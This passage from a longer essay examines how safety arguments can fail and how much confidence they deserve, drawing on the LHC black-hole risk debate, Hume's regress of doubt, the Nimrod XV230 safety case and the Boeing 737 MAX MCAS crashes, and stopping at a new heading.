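In a footnote, Ord and colleagues observe that an argument can allow for a mistake in one of its parts, for example by proving the same point in two ways, but can never fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed. Doing so "would require an additional higher-level argument", which in engineering terms is another external layer. Ord and colleagues don't consider the situation hopeless, because a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt, as both would have to fail. They praise Giddings and Mangano for combining several arguments.

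How much the doubt shrinks depends on whether the arguments fail together, as it did with Lean's proof checkers. The collider case is unusual because the failure of step 1 would make step 2 stronger. A black hole would lose its charge by the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles. This mechanism relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. If step 1 fails because Hawking radiation doesn't happen, the Schwinger mechanism probably doesn't happen either. The black holes would then keep their charge, and the Earth would have been collecting them harmlessly all along.

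However, this connection may not hold. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) note in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* that Hawking radiation depends on what happens at a black hole's horizon, while the Schwinger mechanism does not. Unknown physics at the horizon could therefore prevent Hawking radiation without preventing the Schwinger mechanism, so they assessed both charged and uncharged black holes for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

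They also found a fault in how Giddings and Mangano had calculated the number of black holes the Earth would trap. The calculation assumed that all the black holes had the lowest possible mass and the same sideways momentum. For the proposed collider, the assumption about mass alone would miss about half of the trapped black holes. Undercounting them errs on the unsafe side, but it doesn't undermine the safety argument for the LHC, because that argument depends on what a trapped black hole would do, not on how many there are.

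A safety argument for one collider does not automatically carry over to the next. For the larger machine, Sokolov and Pshirkov could rule out stable charged black holes completely, but could rule out uncharged ones only if gravity becomes strong at an energy below 7.3 trillion electronvolts. They hoped that better data on cosmic rays would rule out the remaining cases.

### The number without a source

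The weak point in the analysis by Ord and colleagues is P(X | ¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. They say that "we really have very little idea" what it should be. In their example they set it at one in a thousand. If it were one in a million, the overall risk would be about two in a billion, only twice the report's figure, but if it were one in ten, the risk would be one in 10,000. Without a value for P(X | ¬A), the formula shows only that the overall risk is between about one in a billion and one in a thousand.

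Johnson takes error rates of one in ten and one in a hundred from other sciences and treats them as a rough upper limit on the risk from the LHC. He warns that this limit is not an estimate of the risk, which may be far lower.

Part of the trouble is that ¬A covers both a misplaced decimal point and a mistake in quantum theory. Either would make the argument unsound, but they should not cause equal alarm. Neither the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found nor the undercount in the black-hole paper changed the conclusion. This is some evidence that P(X | ¬A) is small, but two cases are too few to tell whether it is one in a hundred or one in a million. They are also a biased sample, because a flaw that hid a fast-acting catastrophe would have left nobody to report it.

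The LHC's years of operation add little evidence that it is safe. For one possible number of extra dimensions, a black hole created there could take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth.

One could instead fall back on what seemed likely before anyone made the argument. Giddings and Mangano list what would have to be true for the LHC to make dangerous black holes: extra dimensions of a suitable kind, no Hawking radiation, and some way for the black holes to lose their charge. This combination seems very unlikely, but physicists base that judgment on current theory, and ¬A includes cases where current theory is wrong.

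Some critics objected that the same analysis would count against dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. The reply is reasonable, but supporters of the LHC could make a similar argument. Johnson quotes Hawking as calling the machine "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out". If there was even a small chance that this was true, leaving the LHC off also carried a risk.

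Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The combined estimate is

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is still about a hundred times the report's figure. But the 90 per cent is another guess, and someone could doubt it in turn.

### Hume's regress of doubt

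David Hume argued in section 1.4.1 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that doubts of this kind would destroy all belief if people followed reason alone. *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius* (Peijnenburg and Atkinson, 2020) illustrates his argument with someone who adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. People make slips, so the answer is only probably right. The person could also be wrong in judging that it is probably right, so that judgement is only probably right too, and so on without end. Hume thought that every new doubt must lower the probability, until "at last there remain nothing of the original probability".

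He did not expect anyone to stop believing in sums. Since people do keep their beliefs, he concluded that belief depends more on custom and feeling than on reasoning. But if the argument is valid, anyone who applies the formula for P(X) to its own inputs often enough will lose all confidence in every safety report.

Peijnenburg and Atkinson think Hume's argument is invalid on its usual reading. Many commentators, including some who defended Hume, treated the probability that the sum is right as the chance that it is right if the judgement about it is true, multiplied by the chance that the judgement is true. Multiplying an endless series of such factors normally gives zero. But this product omits the chance that the sum is right even though the judgement is false. The correct formula has a second term for this case, just as the formula for P(X) has a term for flawed arguments.

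Let a be the probability that a claim is true if the next layer is true, and b the probability that it is true if the next layer is false. If pₙ is the probability of the claim at layer n, then

pₙ = a pₙ₊₁ + b (1 − pₙ₊₁) = b + (a − b) pₙ₊₁

When a and b are the same at every layer, an endless series settles on the value p for which p = b + (a − b)p, which is

p = b / (1 − a + b)

With a = 0.99 and b = 0.5, this is 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98. The probability approaches this value as layers of doubt are added. If the next layer is certain, the claim has a probability of 0.99. If that layer is open to doubt but the one above it is certain, the probability is 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.99, or about 0.985. One more layer of doubt lowers it to 0.983. Each new doubt has about half the effect of the one before. Ten layers up, changing a claim from certainly true to certainly false would change the result by 0.49¹⁰,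 which is less than one part in a thousand.

Extra layers can even raise the probability. In one example from Peijnenburg and Atkinson, a is 0.8, b is 0.3, and the doubter gives the highest layer even odds. The probability of the original claim climbs from 0.55 towards 0.6 as layers are added. They refer to *Fading Foundations* (2017) for the general proof, in which a and b can vary from layer to layer. The result helps the infinitist answer to Agrippa's trilemma because it gives an endless chain of reasons a definite and often high probability.

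### How much depends on b

The result is less comforting when b is small. With a still at 0.99, the series settles at 0.91 if b is 0.1, at 0.5 if b is 0.01, and at zero if b is zero. Hume's collapse therefore happens when a claim cannot be true unless the layer above it is true. Millican, in *Hume’s Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, gives the example of a bet that pays only if every prediction in a series comes true. Distant layers also matter much more when b is small. If b is 0.01, a claim ten layers up still has about four-fifths of the influence of the original one, because 0.98¹⁰ is about 0.82.

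If a is 1 and b is 0, each layer is true exactly when the next one is. The formula then gives 0/0, so the series does not determine a probability. In a chain of exact logical equivalences, every layer has the same probability, and someone has to supply that probability from outside the chain.

Millican doubts that Hume meant what Peijnenburg and Atkinson suggest, and rejects the regress for a different reason. He imagines solving a quadratic equation when a mistake would cost $1,000. If you have got 95 per cent of such equations right in the past, it makes sense to pay up to $50 for insurance. Checking your records again might show that the true figure is 97 per cent, which should make you more confident. Thomas Reid raised this objection to Hume in the eighteenth century. To judge how reliable your estimate is, you would need new information, such as a record of how accurate your past estimates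 of your reliability were. People rarely have this, and Millican argues that without it reason does not oblige them to continue the regress.

This is a better reason to stop than running out of money, and it suits many engineering decisions. But with the LHC the information ran out much earlier, because nobody had a record of how often safety arguments about new physics fail, let alone how reliable estimates of that rate are.

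A probability of 0.98 is enough for believing a sum, but it is too low when the planet is at risk. If endless doubt about the report in the original example left P(A) at 0.98 instead of 0.999, the risk of catastrophe would be about 0.02 × 0.001, or one in 50,000, which is 20 times the earlier result.

The mathematics also does not supply values for a and b. At the lowest layer, where the claim is "there will be no catastrophe", b is 1 − P(X | ¬A), for which Ord and colleagues had no source. The values have to come from experience with similar arguments, and people can disagree about which arguments are similar.

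It may be easier to make an argument more reliable than to measure how reliable it is. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and comparing the model's predictions for smaller, more common accidents with what actually happens. They also suggest setting a "red" team that argues the danger is real against a "blue" team that tries to assess it objectively. They believe such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but give no data on how well reviews perform. The LHC's construction gives some reason for caution, because four engineering reviews missed a mistake in the design of its magnet units. One of the units exploded during a test in 2007 because the designers had overlooked what the director of the laboratory that built it called a "very simple balance of forces".

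## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that passed independent review

An independent adviser approved the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, without looking at it. The engineers who reviewed the LHC's magnets, by contrast, presumably looked at the design but missed the mistake in it. About 18 months after the Nimrod safety case was finished, one of the aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, investigated for two years at the Defence Secretary's request and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He proposed changes to how people write safety cases, and researchers have proposed changes to how people check them.

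### The fire

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter service with the Royal Air Force, in October 1969. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes its last minutes, on 2 September 2006. Within 90 seconds of refuelling from a tanker aircraft over Helmand province, the crew received two warnings almost at once, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist near the tail. The aircraft soon lost pressure, and a camera operator reported flames behind the engines on the right-hand side. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw XV230 explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic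 fire suppression.

The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to design flaws that manufacturers had introduced over 20 years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air, in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. On XV230's last flight, fuel probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay beside one of the tanks and caught fire on the duct, which could reach about 400 degrees. Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it properly, so the source of the fuel is uncertain, but Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited it.

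### How the safety case was written

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when work on the Nimrod's was under way. The Nimrod safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Review that appears in *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, and the MOD team that managed the aircraft carried out the third. The independent adviser was QinetiQ, a defence technology company whose predecessors included the laboratory that designed VIPER.

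BAE Systems' list of hazards included the one that probably destroyed XV230, a fire caused by the hot-air duct (Hazard H73). But when BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. For many of these it had only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained. The MOD team did not read the reports carefully. It later assessed the outstanding hazards itself, on what Haddon-Cave considered an unrealistic basis, and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

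QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. Haddon-Cave judged that its representatives asked no intelligent questions, and the company later signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, and apologised, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

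Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. A long operating record is evidence of safety, but much of this one predated changes to the aircraft and its use. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, the aircraft were ageing, and the RAF had been using them more heavily since the late 1990s.

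The record also contained evidence against the assumption. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard the leaks as normal. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. By then the MOD's support organisation was under pressure to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. Chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review* describes how this pressure drew attention away from whether aircraft were fit to fly. People stopped checking partly because they expected to find nothing and partly because their superiors wanted savings.

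### What the adviser's signature was worth

The Nimrod safety case had the external review that the regress argument requires, but the review added almost nothing. QinetiQ's failure to read the reports is enough to explain this. Just counting the open hazards would have shown that the case was incomplete.

Reading the reports might not have saved XV230, however. The MOD team eventually considered H73 and decided it was tolerable. An adviser who also believed that 30 years of flying had shown the aircraft to be safe could easily have agreed. A second opinion helps most when the second person does not share the assumption that misled the first, and QinetiQ's contract as an independent adviser could not guarantee that.

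Formal independence was a poor guide here to how critical a review would be. According to the London Review of Books, Haddon-Cave's inquiry worked in MOD premises, borrowed some of its staff from the ministry and had no statutory powers. On paper it was perhaps less independent than QinetiQ, yet it named the people at fault in the MOD and both companies.

The problem was also familiar from the railways. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) quotes a former railway inspector's evidence to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. The inspector complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

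### From safety cases to risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that people would think about managing risks rather than assume safety. He recommended that they be short and easy to understand, that the armed forces or their regulator, rather than contractors, write them, and that maintainers and aircrew have a major role. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had helped with the original case, and very few people there knew it existed.

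Haddon-Cave also adopted a suggestion from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that a case should argue "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe", and should indicate where more work is needed. Someone who sets out to show that an aircraft is safe can treat an open hazard as a detail to tidy up later, but in a list of controlled risks it is an obvious gap. He had a similar worry about the diagrams engineers often use to present safety arguments, because the top box typically states that the system is safe, and that conclusion could determine the logic below it.

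Bringing the work in-house is a less convincing remedy. In his 2017 speech Haddon-Cave described the safety case as "entirely outsourced", but by the Review's account the MOD's own team wrote the third phase and classified H73 as tolerable. Involving people who had seen the fuel leaks would probably be more useful. According to Defence Equipment & Support, the MOD's procurement body, the Review also led to a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. If the regulator also owns the risk case, as Haddon-Cave recommended, someone independent needs to check the regulator.

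### An argument about the argument

In 2011, Kelly, Richard Hawkins, John Knight and Patrick Graydon proposed a more systematic remedy in "A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments". They thought safety cases became long and confusing by mixing reasons for believing that a system is safe with reasons for trusting those reasons. They recommended separating these into a safety argument, which deals only with hazards and how the design controls them, and a confidence argument, which explains why anyone should trust the safety argument.

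The writers attach the confidence argument to the safety argument at marked points, wherever they draw an inference, cite evidence or rely on background information such as a list of hazards. At each point they explain why they think the step is good enough and what they still do not know.

Suppose, to invent an example, that the Nimrod's safety argument had included the claim that H73 was tolerable because fuel rarely leaked near the duct. The confidence argument would have needed a reason to trust the leak figures, such as confirmation from the maintainers at Kinloss. Nobody had asked the maintainers, so an honest writer would have had to ask them or leave a gap.

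But the confidence argument also draws inferences, cites evidence and relies on background information, and a sceptic can ask for an argument supporting each. If every argument has ten such points and each needs its own argument, the second layer has 100 points and the third has 1,000. The method has no rule for where to stop. One extra layer can still be worthwhile, because it moves the discussion from the duct to the maintenance records, which people can inspect. It helps much less if the same people write both arguments. A team convinced that the Nimrod was safe anyway would probably have cited its 30 years of flying as the reason for confidence.

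### Doubt about logic and doubt about evidence

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, distinguishes doubt about whether a conclusion follows from its premises from doubt about whether the premises are true. A machine can largely remove the first kind of doubt, but not the second. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, turns this distinction into a method for building arguments. Every step must be either a *reasoning step*, which derives a claim from other claims, or an *evidential step*, which supports a claim with evidence such as test results.

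Rushby gives a deliberately simplified example about software:

- Evidential step: test results, with a description of how engineers chose the tests, support the claim that they have tested the software adequately.
- Evidential step: version records support the claim that the tested software is the software in use.
- Reasoning step: if both claims are true, the software in use is correct.

The reasoning step has to be deductive, so its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Here, this requires "adequately" to mean something as strong as "well enough to show that the software is correct". No real set of tests proves that. The doubt remains, but it is now in an evidential step, where Rushby wants people to weigh it.

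To weigh evidence E for a claim C, Rushby recommends comparing how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. One measure is

(P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | ¬C))

It is positive for supporting evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for counterevidence. If a careful reviewer approves 95 per cent of good safety cases and 20 per cent of bad ones, the reviewer's approval scores 0.75/1.15, or about 0.65. An adviser who approves everything without reading it is equally likely to sign a good case and a bad one, so the signature scores zero. Someone who sees only the signature cannot tell which kind of reviewer produced it. They would need evidence about how the review was done, which is another layer of evidence. Rushby concedes that credible probabilities are hard to find and that in practice skilled people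 will usually judge the evidence without calculating.

A harder case for the method is the standard argument that engineers have looked for hazards properly and dealt with all the ones they found, so the system is safe. The argument is not deductive, because they may have missed a hazard. Rushby would change the first premise to "engineers have found all the hazards" and support it with evidence about how thoroughly they searched. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, objects that such a change would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction". Rushby insists that the move "is not a trick", because it forces the writers to commit to a specific claim, which reviewers can then attack. Both seem to be right, since the change makes the argument easier to criticise but no more certain.

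Software can check that every claim in a safety case has some support. In 2004, such a check would have revealed that 40 per cent of the Nimrod's hazards had no resolution. Once the MOD team had entered "Tolerable" for H73, however, the same check would have passed a logically valid argument with a false premise about a duct.

### When no imaginable information would change the verdict

Rushby does not consider valid logic and strong evidence enough, because people may have overlooked something. He takes a further condition from philosophy. Since Plato, many philosophers have analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Bertrand Russell described a case that this analysis seems to get wrong. Someone looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. The belief is reasonably justified and true, but true only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly 12 hours earlier.

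One fix is to require that the justification has no defeaters, such as "the clock has stopped". In Rushby's version, a safety case is *indefeasible* if no new information would make people retract their belief in it or, more realistically, if they cannot imagine any that would. A case is sound if it is indefeasible, its reasoning steps are valid, and its evidence is strong enough.

But defeaters can have defeaters. Rushby uses a well-known example from 1969:

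1. Claim: Tom Grabit stole a book from the library. We saw someone who looked just like him do it.
2. Defeater: Tom's mother says that he is away on a trip and that his identical twin was in the library.
3. Defeater of the defeater: she has dementia. Tom is not away, and he has no twin.

The belief looks justified from the first line alone. The second line removes the justification and the third restores it. The criterion therefore has to be that no defeater remains undefeated, and Rushby remarks that "this seems to invite an infinite regress". For example, the dementia diagnosis might belong to another patient with the same name, and the hospital might have a record that rules this out.

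Rushby does not try to solve this problem. He prefers "to part company with epistemology" at this point, on the grounds that engineers want well-justified beliefs and have little use for philosophers' finer distinctions about knowledge. Leaving those distinctions to philosophers is sensible, but the regress remains, and his approach adds a rule for stopping when nobody can think of another defeater.

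Some series of objections and replies end quickly. Rushby imagines a reviewer who disputes "all men are mortal" because of a CD called "The Immortal James Brown". The reply is that James Brown is dead, and nobody is likely to argue further. Rushby expects a good case to deal with most objections this easily, because its authors will already have considered and recorded them. This also answers the complaint that the criterion would encourage reviewers to raise endless far-fetched objections.

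Read literally, the stopping rule is easier to meet the less a team can imagine, and a team that already believed the Nimrod was safe could have met it without effort. Rushby knows that writers of safety cases tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, so he would have several reviewers with different points of view search for defeaters, and would keep their challenges and the replies as part of the case. Such reviewers would not have needed much imagination with the Nimrod, since H73 was on the list and a duct had ruptured in 2004.

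Rushby also distinguishes two ways evidence can fall short. Testing is always incomplete, but more tests make it less so, and people can decide how many they need. If the tested software is not the software in use, the tests are worthless as evidence, and running more of them will not help. He wants engineers to manage the first kind of shortcoming and eliminate the second. QinetiQ's review had the second kind, because more meetings would not have improved it unless somebody read the reports.

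A deeper objection is that scientific laws hold only under conditions that nobody can list in full, as the philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out. A metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature unless, for example, it is encased in something rigid or someone is hammering one end flat. Jackson gives much the same warning about the environment of a computer system. Rushby accepts that people cannot be certain they have found every condition, but he would rather commit to a definite list, with evidence that it is sufficient, than make an argument that admits there may be others. He acknowledges that his approach requires people to list the possibilities, which is difficult for self-driving cars and other systems that learn from data or meet unpredictable surroundings.

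### What a machine cannot see

Graydon, one of the four who proposed confidence arguments, doubts that putting safety arguments into formal logic is worth the trouble. He searched four digital libraries and found 20 papers that proposed formalising safety, security or similar arguments. Six stated or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in the conclusions, but none gave substantial evidence for this. He worked alone and looked at only the first 60 results when a search returned many, so he may have missed some papers, though probably not a large body of evidence.

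His main point is that a machine can detect only mistakes in an argument's form. One textbook lists eight of these, such as using the conclusion as a premise. A machine can't detect mistakes that depend on what the words mean, which Graydon illustrates with a short computer program:

- Banks are adjacent to rivers.
- The Desert Bank is a bank.
- Therefore the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river.

The program accepts the conclusion, although the Desert Bank is a financial institution. A person would notice this, but the same mistake is harder to spot in engineering. One of Graydon's examples of a formal claim is that thrust reversers are disabled when an aircraft is not on the ground. The Warsaw accident depended on the difference between touching the runway and having both shock absorbers compressed. If a proof uses "on the ground" in the first sense in one place and in the second sense in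 another, a proof checker will treat them as the same.

Graydon adds that a machine cannot, on its own, detect the kinds of fallacies that earlier researchers had found in real safety arguments. People also need to review the formal parts of an argument, not only the parts that remain in ordinary language. For example, a formal premise might give a task's running time measured without interruptions, and a reviewer can judge whether that matters only by seeing how the rest of the argument uses the figure. Fewer people can read a safety case that uses formal logic, which would have been a serious problem at Kinloss.

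In 2010 Rushby wrote that the value of formal checking depends on whether faulty logic is a significant danger in real safety cases. He suspected it might be, because theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own proofs, and he called for experiments. By 2013 he was more confident, writing that proof tools could largely eliminate doubt about logic, but he still described his proposals as speculative. The Nimrod is one example that supports Graydon's view. None of the failings that Haddon-Cave's executive summary lists is an error of formal logic, except arguably the sign-off of a conclusion whose premises were still blank.

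### Twelve ways to calculate confidence

A numerical measure of how much confidence an argument deserved would help. Graydon and Michael Holloway, both of NASA, tested 12 published methods for producing one. According to Rushby, five of these used Bayesian networks, which connect the probabilities of related statements, and another five used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, which allows part of a person's belief to remain uncommitted. Graydon and Holloway changed the examples published by the methods' own inventors and found that every method could produce implausible results.

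This shows that the methods can go wrong, but not how often they would in ordinary use. A single number can mislead. For example, suppose a method averages confidence over 100 hazards, and engineers have excellent evidence about 99 of them and none about H73. The average could be 0.99 even if H73 made the aircraft likely to catch fire.

Counting defeaters is more transparent. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score called a Baconian probability, written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters identified and x is the number resolved. If each open hazard counts as an unresolved defeater, the Nimrod case would have scored at best 60|100 for every hundred hazards in 2004, which might have led someone at the handover meeting to question it. The score would presumably have risen to 100|100 after the MOD team had dealt with the outstanding hazards, but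 readers cannot tell from it which defeaters matter or whether they were resolved correctly.

Rushby mentions one calculation that is safe. In a valid reasoning step, the doubt about the conclusion is never more than the sum of the doubts about the premises. If three premises carry doubts of 1, 2 and 5 per cent, the conclusion carries at most 8 per cent. The rule is of little use for long arguments, because 100 premises with 1 per cent doubt each allow up to 100 per cent doubt about the conclusion.

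### Assurance 2.0

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, of the safety consultancy Adelard and City University in London, combined several of these ideas in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Writers build arguments from five standard blocks, each with conditions for using it correctly. Reasoning steps should be deductive wherever possible. The finished case includes the defeaters raised and the replies to them, so a later reviewer can see what the writers considered.

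Engineers using the method now write cases in a tool made by Adelard, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes connecting the tool to an automatic reasoning program. To counter the tendency to look only for confirmation, the method includes writing counter-cases, which argue that a claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby now also argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case, which fits with Graydon and Holloway's results. Instead, people judge a case by how strong the positive argument is, whether anyone has found defeaters, and which doubts remain.

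A decision to stop is visible in the doubts that remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to part of a safety case for an AI system that criminals might misuse. One claim in the case is that monitoring "detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day", and its writers had recorded a defeater against the evidence for this. Under Assurance 2.0 they must defeat it, mitigate it or accept it as a residual doubt. If the doubt is significant and they can neither defeat nor mitigate it, the case fails. Bloomfield and Rushby leave the people responsible for each system to decide how large a doubt must be to count as significant.

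The MOD team made a decision of this kind when it called H73 tolerable. Assurance 2.0 would have required the team to record its reasons where aircrew, maintainers or a more attentive adviser could have challenged them. If nobody had challenged them, the team could still have accepted the doubt and signed.

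## The Boeing 737 MAX and airliner software: what testing and experience can supply

The people who approved the Nimrod put too much trust in 30 years of flying. A new airliner has no such record, so regulators must certify it mainly on argument, and most of the experience comes after it starts carrying passengers. The Boeing 737 MAX received its American certificate in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor sent a false reading to flight-control software called MCAS, which worked as designed and pushed the nose down.

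### How airliner software gets its certificate

Manufacturers follow two sets of guidelines. DO-178C covers verification, which is whether the code meets its requirements, and ARP 4754A covers validation, which is whether those requirements make the aircraft safe. Rushby considers aviation the clearest example of this division.

The amount of checking depends on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, which classifies each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all aircraft of a type, which regulators usually express as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, count 71 objectives in DO-178C for the most critical software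 and 26 for the least critical level they list.

For a failure classed as major, manufacturers can skip two of the more thorough analyses. One is failure modes and effects analysis, which works out what would happen if each part failed. The other is fault tree analysis, which starts from a dangerous event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

### What MCAS did and what Boeing assumed

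The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found during design that they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which countered the tendency by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, adds that Boeing was also trying to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

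*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes how MCAS worked. The system operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It moved the stabilizer when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, rose above a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

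In 2012 Boeing used a flight simulator to assess what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. It assumed pilots would readily recognise the movement and could correct it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately use trim to remove the extra force on the control column and follow any emergency procedure they had memorised. Boeing expected them to respond within three seconds, in line with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On this basis it classed the hazard as major.

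Boeing's simulation moved the stabilizer without simulating a cause. A false sensor reading would also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and trigger messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Boeing left out these alerts because it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement, whatever its cause. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would correct each movement with trim.

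In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, and kept the hazard in the same class. KNKT gives two accounts of how Boeing checked this. In one, pilots tried the larger movement in the simulator and rated it minor, while in the other, Boeing never simulated it.

### Three flights with a false reading

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Denpasar with a newly fitted left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker started at take-off and continued for the whole flight. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain concluded that the stabilizer was running away and cut off its electric motor with a pair of switches. He turned the motor back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and flew on to Jakarta. His written report mentioned neither the stick shaker nor the switches, and the airline's safety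 department did not process it until the next morning.

By then a different crew had taken off in the same aircraft and crashed into the Java Sea. At the first activation, the captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds, faster than Boeing had assumed. But the captain used the trim switches only after MCAS had been moving the stabilizer for 10 seconds, and took eight seconds the next time. The delay mattered because MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.81 degrees in three seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine. Pulling on the column can hold the nose up for a while, but it does not move the stabilizer.

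After a pause while the flaps were out, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. Towards the end the pilots no longer fully reversed each movement, and the force on the column reached 103 pounds. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a pilot using both hands for a short time.

Boeing then issued a bulletin to pilots emphasising the runaway-stabilizer procedure. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees more than the right one. The crew discussed the cut-out switches after the second activation and apparently used them. But the stabilizer was still tilted too far, and according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary account, the crew confirmed that trimming by hand was not working. The flight recorder shows brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests someone had turned the motor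 back on. MCAS activated again five seconds after those inputs.

### A correct program with the wrong requirement

In Zave and Jackson's terms, S was true on all three flights, because MCAS tilted the stabilizer as specified when it received a high reading. The safety argument also needed an environment assumption in W, roughly that the sensor is right or, if it is wrong, the pilots will quickly trim away the result. As at Warsaw, testing the code against its requirements could not have exposed the error in this assumption. Unlike at Warsaw, W included a prediction about people under stress.

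"The pilots will respond within three seconds" is also imprecise, because it does not specify what counts as a response. The captain who crashed pulled the column within three seconds but took much longer to trim. KNKT finds the delay in trimming understandable, because the crew felt the force on the column and countered that first.

Because Boeing assumed that pilots would correct the problem quickly, it classed the hazard as major, which meant it did not have to carry out the two deeper analyses. KNKT believes that one of these, a failure modes and effects analysis, could have identified the danger of relying on a single sensor. Boeing's engineers presumably knew that one sensor could trigger MCAS, but the analysis would have required them to work out the consequences of a false reading.

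Outside reviewers were poorly placed to catch this. FAA staff had time for only a small fraction of certification work, so the agency let Boeing appoint people to make some of its findings. Indonesian officials spent ten days at Boeing in April 2017 validating the certificate, at the same time as teams from Malaysia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Boeing's presentation covered MCAS, but none of the nine additional requirements the Indonesians identified concerned the system.

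Rushby writes that MCAS appears to have "violated every principle and process of safety engineering and assurance". The NTSB, however, said that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with the regulations and with FAA guidance. According to AINonline's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), that guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots. The House Transportation Committee (2020) reported errors and omissions at multiple stages of development and certification, so Boeing probably both broke rules and followed inadequate guidance. Enforcing the rules would have fixed only the first problem. The NTSB asked for better ways to validate assumptions about pilots because manufacturers were still using the same process for new aircraft.

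### Why testing cannot replace the argument

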